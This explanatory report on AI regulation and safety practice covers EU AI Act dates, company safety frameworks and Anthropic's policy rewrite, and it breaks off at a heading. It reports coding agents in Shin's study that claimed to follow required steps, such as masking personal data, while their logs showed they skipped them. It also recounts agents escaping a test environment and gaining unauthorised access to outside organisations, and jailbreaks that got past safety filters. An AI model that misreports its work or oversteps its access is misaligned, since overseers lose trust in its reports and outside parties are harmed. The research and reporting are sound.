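When the start-up's engineers met, the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these dates:

| Rules | Date they apply |
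|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI, and other transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for certain systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Only two of the start-up's 14 requirements, disclosing the use of AI and marking AI-generated content, come from rules that already apply. Both belong to a group that the engineers rated well. The other 12 concern high-risk systems and wouldn't bind the company's current products even after 2027.

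The delay is mainly because the bodies writing the Act's technical standards missed their August 2025 deadline. The standards help companies understand what to do and authorities know what to check, according to the European Commission. Their lateness therefore supports the engineers' complaint about unclear rules.

The amendments also reduced some paperwork. More small and medium-sized companies can now use a simplified quality-management system. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that somewhat larger firms can now also use simplified technical documentation. Providers have to supply less information when they register certain systems in a sensitive area that they have assessed as not high-risk. Lawmakers kept the registration requirement because they considered it crucial for public accountability.

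Another change weakened the wording of a duty. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they have to take measures to support that knowledge. Lawmakers also made the Act stricter in places by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

The European Union says the simplifications preserve the Act's level of protection. It is too early to test this because the high-risk rules haven't yet applied to anyone. But several of the changes reduce what companies must write down for others to check, and the start-up's engineers valued that kind of work least.

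### Requirements written by software

A company could try to take its engineers' preferences out of tailoring by having software write the list. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues built an open-source tool called TERE4AI for this purpose and evaluated it in November 2026. The tool works in four steps:

1. An AI model breaks the Act into separate duties, permissions and exceptions, and a second model screens them. This happens once, before the tool looks at any product.
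2. The tool reads a product's documentation and proposes facts about it, such as its purpose and how much it does without human involvement. A person can correct these facts.
3. A fixed program uses the facts to decide how risky the product is under the Act.
4. The first model writes requirements for that product and cites the part of the Act behind each one. The second model checks them.

The researchers ran the tool on a system that ranks job applicants' CVs and another that marks out structures in medical scans. It produced 126 requirements for the first and 124 for the second. The start-up's engineers got through 14 requirements in their 90-minute workshop. At that pace, either list would take about 13 hours.

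Five AI ethics experts rated a sample of 37 requirements from 1 to 5. Most gave at least 4 to all 37 for correctness and completeness, and to 35 for clarity. Most also considered 36 specific to the product.

However, agreement between the experts on these four questions was very low as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which ranged from −0.13 to 0.16. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict.

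The experts all thought the output was generally good. About 95% of their ratings were favourable, and pairs of experts gave matching ratings 91% to 93% of the time. But raters who gave favourable ratings at random at that rate would match about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05² ≈ 0.905), so the ratings don't show that the experts could tell the better requirements from the worse ones.

An AI model that rated the same sample didn't solve this problem. It matched the majority rating on correctness and completeness every time, as would a program that always answered "good". On clarity and specificity, it matched the majority less often than that program would have.

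The tool's clearest fault was including some rules that might not apply. At least one expert marked six of the 37 requirements as not specific to the product, and all six came from parts of the Act that offer a choice or apply only under certain conditions. One expert objected that the tool had labelled an optional step "must". Engineers who received such a list would have good reason to shorten it, and might then distrust the items that do apply.

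Any duties the tool missed could matter more for safety, but the experts didn't look for them. They only compared each requirement with the legal text it cited. They weren't lawyers, and none of the people who would have to carry out the requirements took part. The evaluation therefore can't show whether a machine-written list is legally complete or whether engineers would accept it.

The tool's output also depends heavily on the facts it starts with. It left 38 of 44 standard facts blank for the hiring system and 39 for the medical one, because it couldn't find them in the documentation. All five experts agreed that the hiring system was high-risk, but for the medical system three said high-risk, one said prohibited and one couldn't tell. A company that wanted a shorter list could describe its product vaguely or change the facts before the tool classified the product. The tool would move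 the negotiation to an earlier stage unless somebody independent checked those facts.

### AI agents that skip steps

Programmers can connect TERE4AI to a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and uses other programs. If the agent carries out the requirements, the company needs to know whether it did the required steps or only reported that it had. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) tested this in May with six main models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now old. The whole project included 2,031 sessions in 13 experiments.

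Shin compared what agents wrote with logs of the tools they used. The "compliance gap" is the share of sessions in which an agent claimed to follow the method it was given, minus the share in which the log showed that it did. In the main experiment, agents had to check 50 files and could either open each one separately or process them in a batch. Under the default prompt, none of the six models opened the files separately in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the method in all ten of its sessions and followed it in none, a gap of 100 percentage points.

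The default prompt was only "check these files", so that result is less bad than it sounds. A clearly worded requirement helps a lot, but not with every model. When the prompt explicitly told the models not to read in batches, four of the six opened at least 90% of the files separately, but GPT-4o still opened none that way and Llama 3.3 opened 10%.

Compliance also varied greatly with the type of task:

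| Instruction | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Read each file separately | 0% |
| Find and mask personal data before analysing a file | 4% |
| Read three sources separately, then compare them | 20% |
| Report on each file before going on to the next | 63% |
| Record a reason for each decision | 97% |

The most worrying result is that agents handling personal data usually went straight to the analysis without masking anything. They had no batch tool in that test, so they weren't choosing a quicker way to do the same work. Yet when told to record reasons for their decisions, they almost always did, although the start-up's engineers disliked writing records. A company that relies on agents could therefore have good records of checks that the agents never did.

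Shin thinks this happens because training rewards text that people like, regardless of what the model did. The explanation fits the pattern, but the experiments mostly varied prompts and tools, so they don't establish it. They do show that the behaviour can change. Removing the batch tool raised compliance from 0% to 75%, and one correction during the session was enough in all 30 default-prompt sessions where Shin tried it.

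Reading an agent's text was a poor way to check its work. Nine non-expert volunteers read only the text of 29 pairs of sessions and judged whether the agent had complied fully, partly or not at all. By majority vote, they recognised none of the 15 compliant sessions. Random guessing would have got about five right, so the volunteers may have been too suspicious or misunderstood the categories. AI judges did better on the same material, averaging 40% to 53%.

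Shin also argues mathematically that nobody can reliably detect the gap from text alone. The argument shows that readers can't recover information missing from the text, but an agent's text may still contain clues, as the AI judges' results suggest. Automatic scoring of the tool logs was at least 95% accurate.

The start-up's engineers installed similar logs to trace customers' errors. A company could also use such logs to check its agents, and an auditor could inspect them without asking engineers to write another report. The auditor would need the original logs, because an agent's summary could have the same fault as its other claims.

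## AI developers measured against long lists of safety practices

Outsiders checking the largest AI developers rarely get logs like the ones Shin used, so they rely mostly on what the companies publish. Two groups of researchers have used this material to score companies against long lists of safety practices. Their results give some idea of which practices companies adopt and which they omit.

### Eight promises to the White House

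In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting models from theft and labeling AI-generated pictures and sound. There were no penalties for breaking them, and nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept them.

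The commitments also had a narrow scope. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4, so it would not have applied to a company whose new models were less powerful than the leading ones. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best model.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the original wording. They then checked each of the 16 companies against every item, giving a point only if the company's own public documents showed that it had done what the item described by the end of 2024.

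Two researchers scored all 480 combinations separately, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest by discussion. Two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time, so the items evidently left a lot of room for judgement. For example, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children", and Meta got the point for a partnership with Thorn, a child-safety organisation, although the encryption on Meta's platforms prevents child sexual exploitation from being detected.

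The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores also varied widely between items, as the table shows.

| Item | Companies with public evidence of it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a body for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Report what the model should not be used for | 15 |
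| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Belong to a body that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Share non-public information with a government | 2 |
| Test for every type of risk on the list | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams resources or authority | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would probably have done anyway to attract customers. They also all belonged to an information-sharing body, because they had joined a consortium run by a US government institute. Joining a consortium is much easier to document than telling competitors about a dangerous flaw, and the researchers found only seven companies in a body that clearly shared information about risks.

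The commitment on labelling AI-generated content had the highest average, at 92%. Half the companies got full marks because they didn't make models that produce pictures or sound, so they had nothing to label. The other eight averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Six of those eight sat on the steering committee of the coalition that wrote the main industry standard for labels, so companies did best on a requirement that many of them had helped to define. A high score doesn't mean the labels are effective, and *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fairly simple editing removed or forged them.

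### Protecting model weights

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

The 11 companies may have protected their models without saying so. A company has good reasons not to publish the details of its security, and only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Developing models also wasn't the main business of some of the 11, such as Scale AI and Palantir. The scoring treated such cases inconsistently, since a company with no pictures to label got full marks for labelling, while a company with few weights to protect could get zero for protecting them.

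Still, Wang and colleagues found that at least one company had published something on each of the three security items, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of them. The others could probably have said more without helping thieves. Companies averaged only 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero. Secrecy doesn't explain those scores either, because a reward scheme only works if people know about it.

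Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show they had been met, apply only to companies for which they make sense, and require public progress reports. The second recommendation, a form of tailoring, would have shortened the list for several companies without reducing protection.

### Twelve safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised governments that they would each publish a frontier safety framework. This is a policy on how a company will test its most capable models for severe risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what safeguards it will apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve companies that had published one by then. Six others had made the promise but had not published a framework, so the results leave out the companies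 that did least.

The researchers, who worked at the organisation SaferAI, used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They grouped these under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, depending on how fully it covered the subject. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something.

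Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores are much lower than the White House scores, where OpenAI had 83% and Microsoft, which got 18% here, had 73%. Most of the difference comes from the scoring. Wang and colleagues gave a full point for minimal evidence that a company had met a fairly vague promise, while Stelling and colleagues compared young policies with practices that other industries had developed over decades. Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational, so 18% isn't a failing grade in the usual sense.

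The weakest areas are more informative than the totals:

- No company committed to a process for finding types of risk that it hadn't already thought of, and nine scored zero for this.
- No company scored as much as 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words like "severe" without specifying what would count.
- The median score was 6% for measures against loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developer's intentions.
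- All 12 companies scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.
- Seven scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

Companies did much better at explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model, with ten of the 12 scoring at least 50%. They were generally more willing to describe their decisions than to give others the power to challenge them. The start-up's engineers had also given low ratings to duties that mainly help outsiders. Exceptions include G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which promised annual external audits, and OpenAI, whose board can reverse managers' decisions.

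### Copying every competitor's best practice

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best text that any of the 12 had written for each criterion. This suggests that many of the gaps aren't due to technical difficulty, since at least one company has already made each of these promises.

Copying would help most in governance, where it would raise a company's score to 75%, against a median of 20%. Banks and nuclear plants have long had risk committees and internal auditors, which AI companies could borrow. In risk analysis, copying would raise a company's score only to 39%. Stelling and colleagues think the methods needed there may not exist yet.

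The 54% is probably somewhat generous. It is calculated from the highest of 12 scores on each of 65 criteria, and when researchers have to use their judgement, the highest score will tend to be one on which they were a little lenient. On 16 of the criteria, the best text came from outside the five leading developers. A company with less capable models can promise a lot because it is unlikely to have to act on the promise soon.

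### What the scores leave out

Stelling and colleagues scored what the frameworks contained, and Wang and colleagues scored what companies had disclosed. Neither group inspected a company or observed its work, so the scores would be too low for a careful company that publishes little and too high for a careless one with a detailed policy. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing its test results, although it had committed in its framework to sharing them.

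The criteria also don't measure whether a promised process is any good. A company could score highly for setting a clear danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to trigger safeguards in time. Scores also depend on what is assessed. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind on its framework, but AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

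SaferAI had helped write one of the frameworks it scored, G42's. G42 came third overall, with 24%, and got 90% for its risk committee and for its external audits. Three of the researchers had also helped write the proposal that their criteria came from. The researchers disclosed their work for G42 and published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check for favouritism. But a company helped by the people who wrote the criteria is likely to cover the subjects they look for, whether or not it is safer.

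### Promises that changed between versions

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them. In February 2025, xAI published a draft that included specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. The order of events doesn't prove that xAI dropped the thresholds because of Grok 4, but it closely resembles Silicon Valley Bank changing its risk model after a bad result.

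In the final version, xAI also dropped a commitment to have outside experts test the safeguards, and said instead that it "may" give such experts fuller versions of its publications. It had originally promised to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, but later said only that it might.

Google DeepMind made similar changes in the third version of its framework. The previous version named three internal councils with a role in its decisions, while the new one referred to an "appropriate governance function". The previous threshold for models that speed up AI research gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example, while the new one mentioned only "historical rates". The new version also allowed the company to consider how much risk a model would add to what competitors had already released. However, Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four main risk areas that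 the researchers looked for.

These are cases of weakening on paper, although the companies may have kept the stricter practices internally. Neither company published a clear justification, which makes it hard to tell whether it had learned that the old rule was a bad one. (Anthropic, which dropped a more important promise in 2026, did explain itself at length.)

If companies judge a model's risk by comparing it with competitors' models, then when one company lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs and still claim that they are adding little risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors ignore them. Together, these points suggest that companies can't easily solve the problem individually.

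The law may also encourage vague wording. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and they can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it. The fines give companies a reason to keep their commitments, but also to word them vaguely enough that they are hard to violate.

### What experts had agreed on in 2023

Before most of these frameworks existed, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked experts about 50 practices that leading AI companies might follow, and reported the results in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The researchers invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied.

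On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each practice, and all but one practice had majority support. Staff at AI companies agreed most strongly, with an average score of 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.36 for respondents from civil society and 1.16 for academics.

The table compares four of the most popular practices with what companies later wrote in their frameworks. The match is rough because the later criteria are narrower than the survey's statements.

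| Practice | Experts who agreed in 2023 | What Stelling and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before release | 98% | 10 of 12 companies score at least 50% for explaining how they make development and release decisions |
| Have third parties audit models | 98% | No company scores above 50% for having outsiders repeat its tests |
| Red-team models (attack them to find faults) | 98% | No company scores above 10% for using this to find new types of risk |
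| Monitor systems and their uses | 98% | 9 of 12 score 10% or less for an internal process to spot new risks after release |

So agreement was a poor guide to what companies would later commit to. One reason is that respondents gave up nothing by agreeing. The median respondent finished the survey in 11 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer, and didn't have to consider budgets or release dates. Respondents also spoke for themselves. Schuett and colleagues chose them for their knowledge of AI safety and governance, so those at companies were probably much like the "champions" in the experiment with fictional stories, and couldn't commit their employers to anything.

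The researchers had also taken some of the 50 practices from what companies already did or planned to do, so it isn't surprising that staff supported them. The least popular practices involved competitors or the government. For example, notifying other companies before releasing a model averaged only 0.4. Respondents were least sure about enterprise risk management, a standard way of coordinating how a whole company manages risk, and about a quarter answered "I don't know". In the later scoring, no company had a central team that clearly coordinated all its work on AI risk.

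### Europe's negotiated code

The European Union instead negotiated its list, the Code of Practice, with the companies it would cover. The Code explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. Independent experts wrote three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, with comments from developers, researchers and campaign groups. The European Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025.

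The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter, the longest, covers only models that pose "systemic risk". According to the European Commission, a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, and is presumed to pose systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵, a hundred times as many.

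The safety measures changed in several ways during the negotiations:

| Subject | Earlier draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Number of safety commitments | 16 (March 2025) | 10 |
| Outside assessment before release | A separate commitment, covering risk assessment and tests of the model (March 2025) | A requirement in an appendix, covering tests of the model |
| Protection for staff who report problems | A separate commitment (March 2025) | Part of a measure on risk culture |
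| Large-scale discrimination | One of six named systemic risks (November 2024) | Not among the four risks that every company must assess |

The number of commitments fell from 16 to 10, but the substance changed less than that suggests, because the drafters mostly merged duties or moved them to other places, and the appendix still binds companies that sign. The outside testing requirement has two important exceptions. A company can skip testing if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if it looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception is reasonable in a field with few evaluators, but it gives companies a reason not to look very hard.

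The text on discrimination is a clearer case of weakening. In March 2025 several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act complained that the draft had made it voluntary to assess some risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The final text partly addressed this complaint by requiring companies to consider such risks when they draw up their own lists, but companies have a lot of freedom to conclude that a particular risk isn't systemic. The four risks they can't leave out are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

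Campaign groups also objected to the process, especially the workshops where model developers could discuss the drafts with the people writing them. There was good reason to consult developers, because they know things about testing models that few others know. But they also had the most to gain from lighter duties, and the published drafts don't show which changes came from expertise and which from self-interest.

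### The industry's case for proportionality

Industry groups still thought the Code was too demanding. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, called the final version a disproportionate burden. It had earlier objected that the drafts required outside risk assessments when the Act did not. This is a fair legal point, since the Act requires evaluations but lets developers do them themselves. It is weaker as an argument about safety, because nearly all the experts in the 2023 survey, including those at AI companies, had supported third-party audits.

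Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed all three chapters but warned that the rules could slow AI in Europe. Microsoft also signed, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and criticised the copyright rules as overreach. The company was therefore willing to accept the part of the Code with the most safety work, even though its own framework scored just 5% for treating risks, the lowest of the 12. Signing doesn't show that it had the necessary safeguards, but it does suggest that companies' objections to a long list aren't always about the safety items.

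Companies that don't sign the Code still have to obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply, which limits what they gain by refusing. The Code could therefore be made more acceptable to them without exempting anyone from the law, although a weak Code would make the law easier to satisfy.

Yoshua Bengio, who had chaired one of the groups that drafted the Code, wrote with colleagues in November 2025 that it was too early to know whether the Code and similar schemes would work. Outsiders may still find it hard to judge, because signatories send their frameworks and reports on each model to the Commission but have to publish summaries only where this is necessary for dealing with systemic risks.

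### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, test a model itself, require a developer to reduce risks, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The delay to the Act's high-risk rules didn't affect these powers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

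The AI Office still prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues". But it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, had found the office very cooperative until then. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions.

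The AI Office then turned to two incidents. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment that summer and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily provided documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews report.

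Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Stelling and colleagues had given companies' frameworks low scores on external evaluation and monitoring in particular. A regulator that can reject a company's documents and ask for more is much more likely to find empty promises than a researcher who can only read what the company publishes.

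The list may not cover what went wrong. Both incidents involved tests, and Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the investigation as raising the same question. If the lawyers are right, a company could comply with every rule that applies to it and still have a dangerous accident before release. The remedy would be to extend the law to cover testing, since better compliance with the existing rules wouldn't help.

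### The American accord

The United States has returned to voluntary promises from AI companies, this time with deadlines and outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for all AI, with President Trump. In December, the Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

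Audits would fill one of the largest gaps in the 2023 commitments, which included no way of checking whether companies kept them. They would also be a real change for some of the six, such as Google DeepMind and Meta, which each scored 10% for external audit because their frameworks mentioned outside expertise without committing to an audit.

Companies have to hire their auditors a month before the standards for internal controls are due. If the standards turn out to be demanding, a company may have hired an auditor without the right skills. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that a company could satisfy a promise of third-party audits by choosing auditors who lacked expertise or independence.

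The scope of an audit matters at least as much. In the framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic promised an outside review roughly once a year, one of the strongest commitments of its kind. But the review covered only "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under those terms, an auditor could report that a company had skipped a required test, but not that the test was too easy.

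## Anthropic's change from required safeguards to public goals

Anthropic's safety framework, which got the highest of the twelve scores in 2025, originally committed the company to stop if its safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with a list of goals it is allowed to miss. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that this would make the company's models safer because staff do better work on targets they consider reasonable and achievable.

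### The 2023 policy

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a framework of this kind. The policy consisted of if-then commitments, which required the company to have a particular set of safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, for example, came to include filters that block dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic (2026) explains in its announcement of the new policy that it defined the early levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in later.

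Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards. So if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would have to pause.

The policy also had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces how it expanded. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global disaster. From the policy's second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers thought the commitment was unconditional.

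The company revised the policy several times before and after the rewrite:

| Version | Took effect | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First policy |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Makes the rules for tests and safeguards less detailed, and allows six months between rounds of testing instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds thresholds for weapons development and AI research |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop |
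| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the pause commitment, adds a roadmap and risk reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold, and states that the company may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
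| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold again, and requires the company to disclose when it redacts a risk report |

Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the latest on 2 December 2026.

The 2024 changes followed lapses that Anthropic itself had reported. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed better tracking of compliance and more flexible rules.

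### What version 3 requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under its own plan, Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons. The recommendations for the industry include much harder measures for more capable models, such as security that could probably stop a state from stealing the weights. Anthropic will promote those measures but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

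The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of dated goals, and Anthropic grades its own progress on them. Anthropic also has to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally. In each report, it must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that competitors are creating similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report.

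The policy requires an outside review of a report in only two cases. One is when the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The other is when the trust asks for a review. Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like. None of the twelve frameworks scored in 2025 had promised outside evaluators that freedom, so in this respect the policy became stricter.

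Anthropic also keeps a conditional duty to delay. If it is about to develop a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if all its relevant competitors can make that argument and it can't.

### Karnofsky's argument

In 2023, Karnofsky helped develop the idea of these policies with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He joined Anthropic full time in January 2025, but his essay gives his own views. He wants "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain", because he thinks measures that are very burdensome but have small benefits eventually reduce safety.

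People who have to carry out a safety measure they find unreasonable may work hard to meet its literal requirements while ignoring its purpose. Many of them are the company's most safety-minded employees, so the work takes them away from things they consider more important. Others come to resent safety rules in general, which makes the next rule harder to introduce.

Fixed commitments also depend on how well the people who write them predict what will matter in three years. A rule based on a correct prediction makes it harder for the company to do the wrong thing, but one based on a wrong prediction makes it harder to do the right thing. Karnofsky now thinks good predictions are rarer than he once thought.

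Under the old policy, if Anthropic had declared that a model had reached one of the highest thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, possibly for years. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models were less capable than that, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but a rule with a drastic penalty can make the people who apply it less willing to conclude that it has been triggered.

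He concludes that a company should set ambitious but achievable goals. He compares this to a five-kilometre race, which he runs faster when he aims for his personal record than when he aims for the world record. He also thinks embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews are enough to make people take a public goal seriously.

The first part of this argument fits what happened in hospitals and device companies, where people filled in forms to satisfy an inspector or a manager. The point about measurement is harder to check. In February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required subjective judgements. Pressure could easily influence a decision like that, and an outsider could not tell whether it had.

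### Jailbreaks

Karnofsky's best example is a case where the old policy worked. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic had to make it hard for people to get help with chemical and biological weapons by "jailbreaking" its models, or tricking them into answering forbidden requests. Researchers developed filters called Constitutional Classifiers, largely because of pressure from the policy.

Engineers also had to build the filters into the company's products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who deserved an exemption, and made sure that partners selling the models used the same filters. These people had different managers and priorities, and some had their own opinions about what was dangerous. A senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, met regularly with the departments to coordinate the work. Karnofsky believes Anthropic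 would not have achieved this level of protection without something very similar to the policy, but he is unsure whether it was worth the effort.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, doubts that the result would stop a serious attacker. In the comments on Karnofsky's essay, he estimated that anyone could jailbreak any model in about ten hours. Other commenters pointed out that his example involved a chemical weapon, which the ASL-3 filters did not cover at the time. A member of the team behind that example replied that they had later got past the biological filters too, in roughly 40 hours, and that the weakness had since been fixed. The filters therefore make an attack harder, but by an uncertain amount.

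The example doesn't clearly support the new policy either, because Anthropic achieved this while it was still committed to holding back a model whose safeguards weren't ready. Karnofsky thinks the motivation came mostly from everyone knowing that leaders had publicly backed the goal, but leaders may have backed it because a launch depended on it. The public backing and the launch requirement were both in place at the time, so we can't tell from this success which one mattered.

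### Security

The results of the security standard were mixed. It led Anthropic to hire and build more, and to limit how much data could leave its systems, which makes stealing a model's weights slower. But staff disagreed about its goal. Some thought it should prevent even a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought such employees were out of scope, and he thinks the company probably met that narrower target even without the data limits.

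In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic changed the text in favour of the easier reading. Earlier versions had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, which weakened the standard on paper. Anthropic's reason was that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. The reason is plausible, but the company narrowed the requirement just as it had to meet it.

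Karnofsky also worries that the focus on weights drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have made the company more secure overall.

### The levels nobody could reach

The higher levels were generally understood to require protection against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance their models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing or slowing down drastically. RAND, a research organisation, had described the highest security level it defined as "currently not possible".

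According to Karnofsky, the urgency that had driven the ASL-3 work disappeared. Staff could attempt long shots that would probably waste resources, or they could make gradual improvements and hope the threshold didn't arrive soon. In 2023 he already suspected that security against states would be out of reach if AI advanced quickly, but thought it was worth agreeing that it was desirable. He also assumed that companies would object to anything they couldn't achieve and negotiate the list down, but the people bound by it left the hardest parts in place for more than two years.

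Habryka had been telling people for years that the target was impossible. He says that Anthropic employees dismissed this and told him to defer to the company's security chief. This supports Karnofsky's view that the requirement was bad. It also weakens the case for letting the company decide what is achievable, since by his account its staff dismissed an amateur's correct warning.

### The case against the change

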